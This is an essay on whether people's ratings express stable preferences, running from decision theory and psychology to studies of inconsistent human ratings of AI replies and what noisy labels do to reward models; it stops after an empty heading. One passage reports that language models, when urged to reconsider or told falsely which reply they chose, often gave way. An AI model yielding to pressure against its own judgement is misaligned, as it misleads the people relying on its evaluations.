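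Memories of things that were never rewarding in themselves can help too. In *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* (2013), Bornstein and Daw give the example of a chess player who picks a move by predicting her opponent's replies. Such links matter most when all the options are new. They are also why adding up the values of an option's parts can fail. Someone who likes milk in her tea and lemon in her tea will dislike the two together, because the milk curdles. If she doesn't know that it curdles, she faces an unknown consequence, as does someone rating mussels with moss if the two behave oddly together.

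She may also know how she feels about clean water and about open views, even if she has never had to trade one for the other. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied what kind of experience makes preferences about such trade-offs stable. They used unpleasant noises because participants would have no history of choosing between them. The noises differed in loudness, length and number of points, and most of a student's pay depended on the points.

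The 84 students first completed 20 rounds in one of four groups. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third group made easy choices between two identical noises that earned different numbers of points. The fourth made hard choices, such as one between six seconds of noise for 0.15 points and six seconds of a louder noise for 0.40. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises, said how sure they were of each choice, and divided 100 points among the ten to show which they preferred. The researchers counted how often a choice contradicted these final ratings.

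In the planned comparisons, the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. The researchers based their conclusion that hard trade-offs settle preferences fastest on the trend over the 45 choices. Three groups became significantly more consistent. In the group that had heard the noises without choosing, for example, contradictions fell from 35 to 21 per cent. The hard-choice group showed no such trend, which fits the idea that its members had done their learning earlier.

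The result on confidence is clearer. Students who had made easy choices were significantly more confident in their later preferences than those who had made hard ones, but no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that the easy group mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own preferences. Similarly, after a morning of comparing good plans with obviously bad ones, a rater may feel confident in her scores without having learned how she trades one good thing against another.

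In a later study, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. They contradicted their ratings in 60 per cent of the first six choices and 49 per cent of the last six, which they also made faster. Hoeffler and Ariely took this as a sign that preferences settle with practice. The improvement was modest, since random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time. Drifting preferences could also explain the improvement, because the ratings came last and so would match later choices better than earlier ones even if preferences never settled.

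### Unknown consequences

In the engineered wetland example, suppose the rater knows exactly what she wants. She would score the wetland 80 if the filter feeder stays in the quarry and 10 if it gets into the river. If she thinks the chance of escape is 10 per cent, her average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10, or 73. A neighbour with the same standards who puts the chance at 40 per cent gets 52. Their scores differ because they disagree about the chance of escape, a biological question that an ecologist could help them both answer.

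The best-known example of this kind of surprise comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On its 37th move in the second game, it left a group of stones on the lower half of the board and played elsewhere. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes *Wired*'s description of the move as one that might have made sense in another situation but was completely unexpected there. Based on its model of human play, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human making the move at about 1 in 10,000.

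*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some people thought it was a glitch. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, called it strange but beautiful, according to Haikara's interview with one of the program's developers. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in the right place to help AlphaGo win the game.

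The commentators knew what makes a move good, because the rules of Go determine who wins, but they did not know where this move would lead until the game ended. *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that they could not even tell who was ahead when, by Hassabis's account, the program already rated its chances highly.

They could tell little from their surprise about whether the move was good. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a set of daily match reports, also records a real mistake by AlphaGo at move 79 of the fourth game, which Lee won. In the fifth game an early move looked like another mistake, though the reports say it might have been creative. One commentator added that professionals had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. They were revising their views about how to win while still judging moves by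 the same standard.

Scientists who judge research proposals are in a similar position, except that they get no final score to check their judgments against. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, modified an American medical school's competition for research ideas so that it also served as an experiment. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on disease care, patients or research. The organisers assigned the proposals at random and hid the names of authors and evaluators.

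To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard medical list, about 12 on average. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The estimated score fell by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation, between the least and the most novel proposals. The estimate comes from 689 evaluations of proposals from inside the university and controls for topic, length, the applicants' publications and how generous each evaluator was. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the fall. Among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty.

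Boudreau and colleagues think experts misjudge very novel work because they interpret it through what they already know. The researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, but they could not assign novelty at random, and nobody knew how good the proposals really were. They accept that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down.

Evaluators disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the rest. If they had lacked any standard for judging the most novel ones, one might expect those scores to vary more. But they disagreed a great deal about all the proposals, since which proposal they were reading explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores.

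This measure defines novelty as new combinations of familiar keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues say that new research mostly recombines existing knowledge. The evaluators could understand every term in a proposal and still not know whether the experiment would work, because even an easily imagined combination can have unforeseeable consequences.

Reviewers can also err in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024), 79 experts in language processing reviewed research ideas without knowing whether they came from other researchers or a language model. They rated the model's ideas as more novel (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas) but slightly less feasible.

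In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas came out ahead. The criteria were the same as before, but reviewers now had results to apply them to. The study covers one field and a 2024 model, and some ideas may have been carried out poorly, so it doesn't establish how newer systems compare.

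Whether something is new is partly a matter of fact, and experts can get it wrong. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. They found that 24 per cent paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. A reviewer who is not looking for a source may credit such a document with an idea someone has already tried. The rater could make the same mistake about the engineered wetland if a town on another continent had built something like it ten years ago.

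### Missing standards

Suppose the ecologist has answered all the rater's questions. The filter feeder cannot breed outside the quarry, the water will be clean within three years, and she has spent an afternoon in a convincing simulation of the place. She may still be unsure, because one of her standards is that a wetland should be natural. In all the wetlands she has come across, the species were native and the place looked after itself, so she never had to decide which of the two she meant by "natural". The engineered wetland looks after itself but contains no native species.

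Two rules now fit everything she has ever said about wetlands, and they disagree about this one. The scores are invented.

| Option | If "natural" means native | If "natural" means self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered wetland | 40 | 80 |
| Ordinary wetland | 65 | 65 |
| Polluted quarry as it is | 20 | 20 |

She can't find out which rule is hers by learning more about the wetland. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this feature of ordinary concepts in 1945 and called it *open texture*. He observed that we use the word "cat" without trouble, because cats have not grown to a gigantic size, but we have made no provision for one that does.

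The problem is limited, because both rules rank the engineered wetland above the polluted quarry, so the rater can truthfully say that she prefers it to doing nothing. But she has no definite score for it and no definite preference between the two wetlands. She may still fill the gap in her standards herself. She may think about why she cares for natural places and find that she minds people treating living things as equipment. In that case, the "native" rule is closer to what she cared about all along, and she has discovered a preference. If she could have reasoned her way to either rule with equal conviction, she has constructed one. The two cases look the same to an observer, and perhaps to her.

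The same gap appears if the Go example is changed from finding a new strategy to inventing a new game. Hassabis writes that true invention would mean creating a game "as deep and elegant" as Go. Players could judge a new strategy by whether it wins. People know some of what makes a game good, such as simple rules that lead to varied play, but a new game might be deep in a way nobody has yet learned to enjoy, and its first players could not use a final score to decide whether to persevere.

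### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people cannot judge the value of some outcomes before experiencing them. Her examples in *Transformative Experience* (2014) range from tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, to becoming a parent or a vampire.

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, a person must give each possible outcome a value and weigh it by its probability.
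2. When she is choosing how to live, part of an outcome's value to her is what it would be like to live through it.
3. For some experiences, nobody can know what they are like without having them.
4. So before such an experience she cannot give the outcome a value.
5. Some of these experiences also change what she cares about, so it is unclear whether her present or her future preferences should decide.
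6. So she cannot choose rationally in the standard way whether to have them.

One could partly reject the second premise, because a rater may care mostly about the river's health, which does not depend on how it feels to walk beside the river. But the premise is plausible for people who will live next to the quarry.

The third and fourth steps concern knowledge. Someone who has never eaten durian does not know what it tastes like, but her senses of taste and smell and her existing dislikes presumably determine how she would react. If so, Paul has identified a fact that nobody can tell her in words, and the case is one of unknown consequences. Philosophers dispute whether knowing what an experience is like means knowing a fact at all. Either way, she has a valuation if her reaction would be the same however anyone asked about it.

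Richard Pettigrew's reply, in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), depends on this reading. A person who does not know how much she would value an outcome can still hold probabilities over the possible values, just as she holds probabilities over the weather. The expected value of the outcome is then

EU = Σ_i p_i × u_i

where u_i is one possible value of the outcome to her and p_i is how likely she thinks it is that u_i is the right one. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she would love living beside the engineered wetland, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 0.3 chance that she would find it oppressive, worth −5. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5. If the ordinary wetland is worth 4 to her, she should prefer the engineered one. She can get her probabilities from people like her who have lived beside such places. Maskin and Tirole used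 the same device when they counted each party's payoffs as part of the state.

Paul objects that this makes a person treat her own future as a statistic. If she decides whether to have a child by looking up how satisfied other parents are, she gives up choosing from her own point of view, which is how we normally think people should make such decisions. She also cannot know whether she resembles the contented parents or the others, but weak evidence only spreads the probabilities more widely. Giving up her own point of view is a real loss, though it is hard to see why it makes the choice irrational. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences to find out what they are like.

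Her fifth step is harder to answer. At the end of their paper, Hoeffler and Ariely make a similar distinction between gradually finding the trade-offs one likes best, as people did in their experiments, and a change in the ideal itself, as happens with beer. Most people dislike their first sip, begin with light, sweet beers, and later prefer bitter ones. Similarly, a resident who would hate the wetland today might love it after ten years of walking the dog there. Both reactions would be sincere, and no fact about either determines which one should count now.

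Pettigrew took this up in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he proposes that a person combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If the resident's present self values the wetland at 40 and her future self would value it at 80, equal weights on the two give 60. But her answer can lie anywhere from 40 to 80 depending on the weights, so she needs some way to choose them.

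Applying the formula to the two meanings of "natural" raises the same problem. Let p be the chance that the rater will settle on "self-sustaining". The engineered wetland is then worth 40 + 40p, which exceeds the ordinary wetland's 65 when p is above 0.625. This resembles an ordinary calculation under uncertainty, except that p is a forecast of which standard she will adopt, and a page that emphasizes how well the wetland sustains itself may raise p. If one wording raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, the engineered wetland's value rises from 60 to 68, which moves it above the ordinary one.

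### How well people forecast their own feelings

Pettigrew's method also requires people to have sensible expectations about how they will react, and many studies have examined whether they do. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert argue that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings, a tendency they call the *impact bias*. In a 2003 study they published with Elizabeth Dunn, university students predicted how happy they would be in each of the houses where a lottery might place them for the next few years. They expected the house to matter a great deal, but a year later, students in houses they had wanted were about as happy as students in houses they had dreaded.

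Wilson and Gilbert offer two main explanations. People who imagine an event think about it alone and forget everything else that will be going on in their lives. The resident who imagines the engineered wetland pictures only the wetland, but in ten years she will mostly be thinking about her job and her children. People also overlook how good they are at accepting what they cannot change.

Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues challenged much of this evidence in their 2012 paper *Accuracy and Artifact*. Researchers often ask people how they will feel if, say, their candidate loses an election, and people reasonably take this to mean how they will feel about the defeat. Afterwards the researchers ask how happy they are in general, which covers much more than the defeat, so the answers are bound to be milder. When Levine and her colleagues asked about the same feelings both times, people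 forecast the strength of those feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies with matching wording. Levine's group answered that the bias depends on which feelings researchers ask about, which seems the fairest reading. People overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness and are better at forecasting how they will feel when they think about it.

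In a 2012 reanalysis of earlier studies, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling found that people predicted the absolute level of their happiness poorly, but those who expected to be happier than others tended to be so. If that holds for wetlands, raters' forecasts would rank residents in roughly the right order, from keenest to most hostile, but exaggerate how strongly they will feel.

Forecasts improve when people use reports of somebody else's experience. In 2009 Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his profile and photograph, and others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately, although most women expected the profile to be the better guide. This supports Pettigrew against Paul on the practical point, since a stranger's report can be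 better evidence than one's own imagination. Nobody can give such a report about the engineered wetland until a town builds one, so until then the rater has to rely on reports from people who live beside the most similar thing, and judge for herself which thing is most similar.

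## Whether people rate the same AI output the same way twice

Most raters judge answers to everyday questions, greetings, refusals and short pieces of writing, and never see anything like the engineered wetland. If people have settled valuations of any AI output, they should have them for these. The obvious check is to have the same person rate the same output twice, but few datasets record this.

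In *Position*, a paper written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in two datasets that happen to contain some. They argue that researchers have worked hard on combining raters' preferences but have hardly checked whether the answers are preferences at all.

### Similar prompts, different scores

In one dataset, PRISM, people scored language models' replies in conversation out of 100. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people read requests that someone might send to an AI system and scored each from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

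Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. They paired prompts rated by the same person if the similarity of their lists was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms.

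Both figures overstate the problem. In PRISM, people scored replies, but the researchers matched the pairs by prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same reply twice. In the others, the rater had scored two different replies, which may have deserved different scores. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The inconsistency rate was 55 per cent in an appendix that used a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold.

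The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 large gaps came from raters who scored the worse prompt higher, as they should have. That leaves at most 134 of the 673, or about 20 per cent.

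### Forty-four identical replies

The stricter test in PRISM uses only cases where the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. In 44 of these, the rater's scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35. One rater scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate answer about the rules of geocaching at 89 and then 15.

Ghafouri and colleagues coded each case for its content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, how many standards applied, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then assigned each case to one of four explanations.

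| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Confusion or carelessness | Real but unsettled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral and political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

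In a typical case of constructed preference, one rater scored a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 the other. She could have seen the answer as balanced or as evasive. The careless ratings were of replies that only repeated the prompt, one of which got 47 and then 1.

The researchers take the close match between content and explanation as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they had already judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so greetings were almost certain to end up as non-attitudes. The rater's scores for "Hello" could also have varied because she used the scale differently each time, even if her feeling about the greeting stayed the same. She may have given 100 because nothing was wrong with the reply, 50 because there was nothing to judge, and 10 because it gave her no information.

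The 44 cases also cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for having large gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this. Their matching did not cover the earlier conversation, so some gaps may be reasonable, since a model's "You're welcome" might deserve a higher rating after good advice than after bad.

### One request in two wordings

In the other three PluriHarms pairs, the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in different words, so the ratings of these pairs test description invariance.

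| Request | Raters | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 70.8 per cent of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5 per cent were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person scored the two reactor requests at 100 and 0.

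One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. One version of the question about the app asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. The researcher counted these as equivalent, but decided that a phrase about avoiding the risks should lower the score in a pair about self-injury. Some raters may have applied that reasoning to the app. The reactor requests are closer in meaning, though one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdowns. The average score fell by 15 points between them, so the change in wording shifted ratings in a consistent direction.

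The rate of large gaps ranged from 5 to 24 per cent across only three pairs, so the 16.7 per cent figure is weak evidence about prompts in general. It does show that a sizeable minority of people can give very different scores to requests that most readers would consider the same.

### Harm verdicts and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6 per cent of prompts, leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average.

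Here "inconsistent" does not mean that someone rated the same prompt differently on two occasions. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme in which she had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected for as many of her scores picked at random

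A ratio well below 1 means that she scores prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme doesn't help predict her scores.

But a careful rater should not score every prompt on a theme alike. The prompts about grades and personal details at the school averaged 28 and 51, and the researchers expected raters to see that difference. A rater who sees it will have more varied privacy scores than one who gives every privacy question 90. The stricter raters may therefore look more consistent partly because they distinguish less between prompts.

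The appendix also describes simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent raters reversed the whole group's verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent ones did so on 11. The data do not show which panels gave better verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

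They reply to the objection that a better statistical model could treat all this as noise, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability. They make the good point that non-attitudes and constructed preferences call for different remedies. A rater who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A if the contexts bring different values of hers to mind. If the contexts only change the order of the options, her answers reflect the layout, but a noise model cannot tell these cases apart. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency, whereas standard models assume symmetrical errors. This argument relies on the inconsistency ratio and is much weaker.

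Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items, and vary with the wording and content of the prompts. But people who pass attention checks can still rush through greetings, which is where we would expect them to rush. Inattention could explain many of the 25 supposed non-attitudes as well as the four cases of carelessness.

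### Defending a choice that one did not make

Researchers can also test how firmly a rater holds a judgement by telling her that she made the opposite one. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the face she had rejected. People noticed at the time on only 13 per cent of these trials, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

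*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. On half the trials, a second page showed the chosen reply alone and asked why they had chosen it. On four trials per person, 200 in all, that page instead showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

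People objected on 18 of the 200 trials, so 91 per cent of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which reply they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the reply she had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply she had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
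| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 reasons that fit the swapped reply are the best evidence that some people had little preference between the replies. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. Shown the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". This does not prove that there was no preference, because a reply that loses a comparison can still have merits, and they are easier to see when the better reply is no longer on the screen.

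Raters may have given many of the vague reasons because they had forgotten the replies. The replies were up to 500 characters long, and the second page did not identify the reply in question by letter or position. A rater could forget the text but still have the standards she used to judge it, so she might well make the same choice if she saw both replies again.

People may also have trusted the page, which stated their supposed selection as fact. A paid worker who suspects a mix-up may think she clicked the wrong button, or may not want to complain. The 69 reasons that fit the original choice support this explanation, because the people who gave them were still defending the reply they had picked but did not object. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Excluding trials with vague reasons, people either objected or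 gave reasons that fit their original choice on 87 of the remaining 129 trials, or 67 per cent.

An experimenter would have to show both replies again and ask for a fresh choice to separate these explanations. Wu did not do this, but cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues in which people who falsely believed they had chosen a face were more likely to choose it later. This suggests that people can come to prefer something because they think they chose it, much as Simon's students came to like their chosen job more.

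Developers record the rater's original click, and the swap happened after it, so the 91 per cent is not an error rate for training data. Wu notes that ordinary annotation seldom asks for a written reason. Developers have more reason to worry that the participants' own choices agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56 per cent of the time.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. The training data were 160,800 pairs of replies, each labeled to show the better one. Wu swapped the labels on a random share of the pairs and trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

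The Bradley-Terry formula shows what to expect. Suppose a share p of raters prefer A, and a share s of the labels are swapped at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

The table shows how much random swaps would shrink the difference between the two wetlands, which was about 1 with p at 0.73. It also shows the loss of accuracy that Wu measured in the smaller model. Accuracy is how often the model ranks a new pair in the same order as its label.

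| Labels swapped | Expected difference | Measured fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score. Randomly swapping fewer than half the labels preserves that order but shrinks the gap between the scores, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice. In the formula, the gap halves when about 23 per cent of labels are swapped. In Wu's experiments, it halved at 16 per cent for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger.

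Non-random mistakes do more damage. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the narrowest gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40 per cent of test pairs. Reversing the same number of clear-cut pairs changed its ranking of 23 per cent. A rater's answer is also most likely to depend on the wording or layout when the pair is close.

In a further test, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest from up to 64 replies to a prompt. Labels carry no information when half of them are swapped, so the picks of a model trained on them could be no better than random, and they were not. But the model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. The highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless, so rising scores are not evidence that the raters' answers contained a preference.

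Replacing human raters with language models does not avoid the problem. Wu had fifteen models compare replies, then calmly told each that it had chosen the reply it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. Unlike the human participants, the models could reread their earlier answers. When the models had answered with only a letter and no reasons, four accepted the false claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

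### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether people repeat their judgements. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared two replies to each, only one of which used stored facts about them. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers.

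| First answer | Favoured the same reply again | Rate | Lean that would produce this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71 to 29 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85 to 15 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80 to 20 |

The last column assumes that a person favours a given reply with the same probability, q, each time, and that her answers are independent. She then picks the same side twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. By the formula for Converse's interviews, the same rate could also arise if 36 per cent of the answers were firm and people gave the rest by tossing a coin. Asking twice cannot distinguish these two cases, though asking each person many times could.

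Both calculations ignore the middle option, "about the same". People who answered at random and sometimes chose it would favour the same reply both times less than half the time, so 68 per cent is a little further above chance than it looks. But the conditions made consistency easier, because people judged answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs of replies that differed substantially. With only ten people, the rate for "slightly better" could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent.

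The link with stated strength suggests that people have some idea of how firm their preferences are. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, however, felt as strongly about the choices they reversed as about the ones they did not. Near-indifference may therefore explain much of the change from one day to another, but not the changes between choosing and pricing. The researchers dropped the "slightly better" answers when they tested their reward model, which made the remaining answers more reliable but left out the hard cases.

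People are more consistent when they judge what a reply is like than when they say which one they prefer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two AI replies were on a scale of 1 to 5, and later repeated some pairs in reverse order. Of the 24 repeat ratings of overall similarity, 16 matched the original and none differed by more than a point. Repeat ratings of similarity in meaning and in form were even more consistent. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, so the comparison with 15-point gaps on a 100-point scale is rough, but it suggests that people are not careless about AI text in general.

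### Stable averages and unstable people

By contrast, some researchers report that human ratings are almost perfectly reliable. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. People compared versions of a reply with the advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. The researchers used an extended Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how strongly people favoured each position. They repeatedly split the 258 conversations into random halves and compared the estimates from the two halves. The agreement between halves, called *split-half reliability*, was 0.975 for overall preference when the advertisement was labelled "sponsored" and 0.966 when it was not, where 1 is perfect agreement.

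This test split the conversations, not the people, and did not ask anyone to judge the same comparison twice. It shows that the average preference for each position would hardly change with a different set of conversations, but not how consistent any one person was. Ai and colleagues claim only that the combined signal is stable.

A group's average preference can be stable even when individual raters change their answers. If 73 per cent of raters choose the engineered wetland, it may be that 73 per cent firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the alternative, or that every rater wavers and picks it 73 times in 100. In both cases, any large random half of the group would favour it by about the same margin. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two cases, because all the firm raters would repeat their answers, but only about 61 per cent of the wavering ones would.

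PluriHarms includes a question about finding weaknesses in an app, worded two ways. The average scores for the two wordings were 48.2 and 49.3, but 20 of the 90 raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Some raters scored the second wording higher and others scored it lower, so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages.

A developer who wants only the group's average can ignore changes in individual ratings that cancel out, but not a shift in one direction. The average score for the reactor request depended on its wording. Splitting the raters into halves would not reveal this, because both halves would have read the same words. Split-half reliability can therefore be high even when the question helped to produce the preference.

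### What nobody in these studies rated

Almost all this evidence concerns ordinary text, such as greetings, advice, factual answers, chatbot advertisements and requests for harmful information. None of these studies asked people to judge an unprecedented outcome twice, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to one. A rater has almost nothing to base a preference on when scoring a greeting, while the engineered wetland involves several things she cares about. Her case is closer to the 14 constructed preferences in PRISM, where several standards applied and the rater had not settled how to weigh them.

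She might score the wetland less steadily than a chat reply, because she has had no practice judging such things, but she might also seem steadier, because she would remember such an unusual page and her score for longer than three days. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate descriptions of many unprecedented outcomes, then asking again several months later, with different wording for some of them. These datasets contain no such answers.

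## How the form of the question changes ratings of AI output

An experimenter can keep an output fixed and change only the question, by asking for a choice instead of a score, playing the text aloud or naming its author. Such a change can narrow the gap between a rater's scores or reverse their order. Suppose a rater scores the engineered wetland 72 and the ordinary one 65. If she would give them 61 and 60 in a new format, the gap has narrowed but the order is the same. If she would give them 61 and 64, the order has reversed, and procedure invariance fails. A reward model trained on the narrower gap learns to score the engineered wetland higher by a smaller margin, while one trained on the reversed scores learns to score the ordinary wetland higher.

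### Scores and choices from the same experts

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies to score and compare Chinese paintings rather than AI output. The study used 150 paintings of three kinds, with five specialists judging each kind. Each specialist scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. After two days' rest, the specialists compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities and named a winner or a tie.

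Although the researchers showed the experts reference paintings for the levels of the scale before scoring began, the experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

| Agreement among the five experts | Choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is identical rankings) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
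| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Pairs on which all five gave the same verdict | 42.4% | 28.7% |

For the last row, the researchers turned each expert's scores into verdicts on the pairs she had compared.

None of these figures compares an expert's scores with her own choices. Five people could agree closely with one another in both formats and still rank the items differently in each. The experiment therefore shows that the format changed how much the experts agreed, but not whether it reversed any of their preferences. Zhao and his co-authors cite a 2024 study by Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover, in which ratings and rankings from the same annotators disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. Some of those disagreements may be weaker than reversals, with a tie in one format and a win in the other.

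The coarse scale probably explains part of the gap in agreement. If an expert spreads 50 paintings evenly over five scores, 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs are tied, and any other spread leaves more ties. The experts also made their choices after scoring the paintings, so they already knew every painting, and they spent about 108 of their 115 hours on the choices. The researchers found the same advantage for choices after equalising the number of judgements in each format, but they accept that familiarity may have contributed.

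Choices helped most with overall quality and mood, and least with colour. These experts had years of training and written criteria for every level of the scale. A rater scoring an engineered wetland has neither, so I expect her scores to depend at least as much on how she happens to use the numbers.

### The same words read or heard

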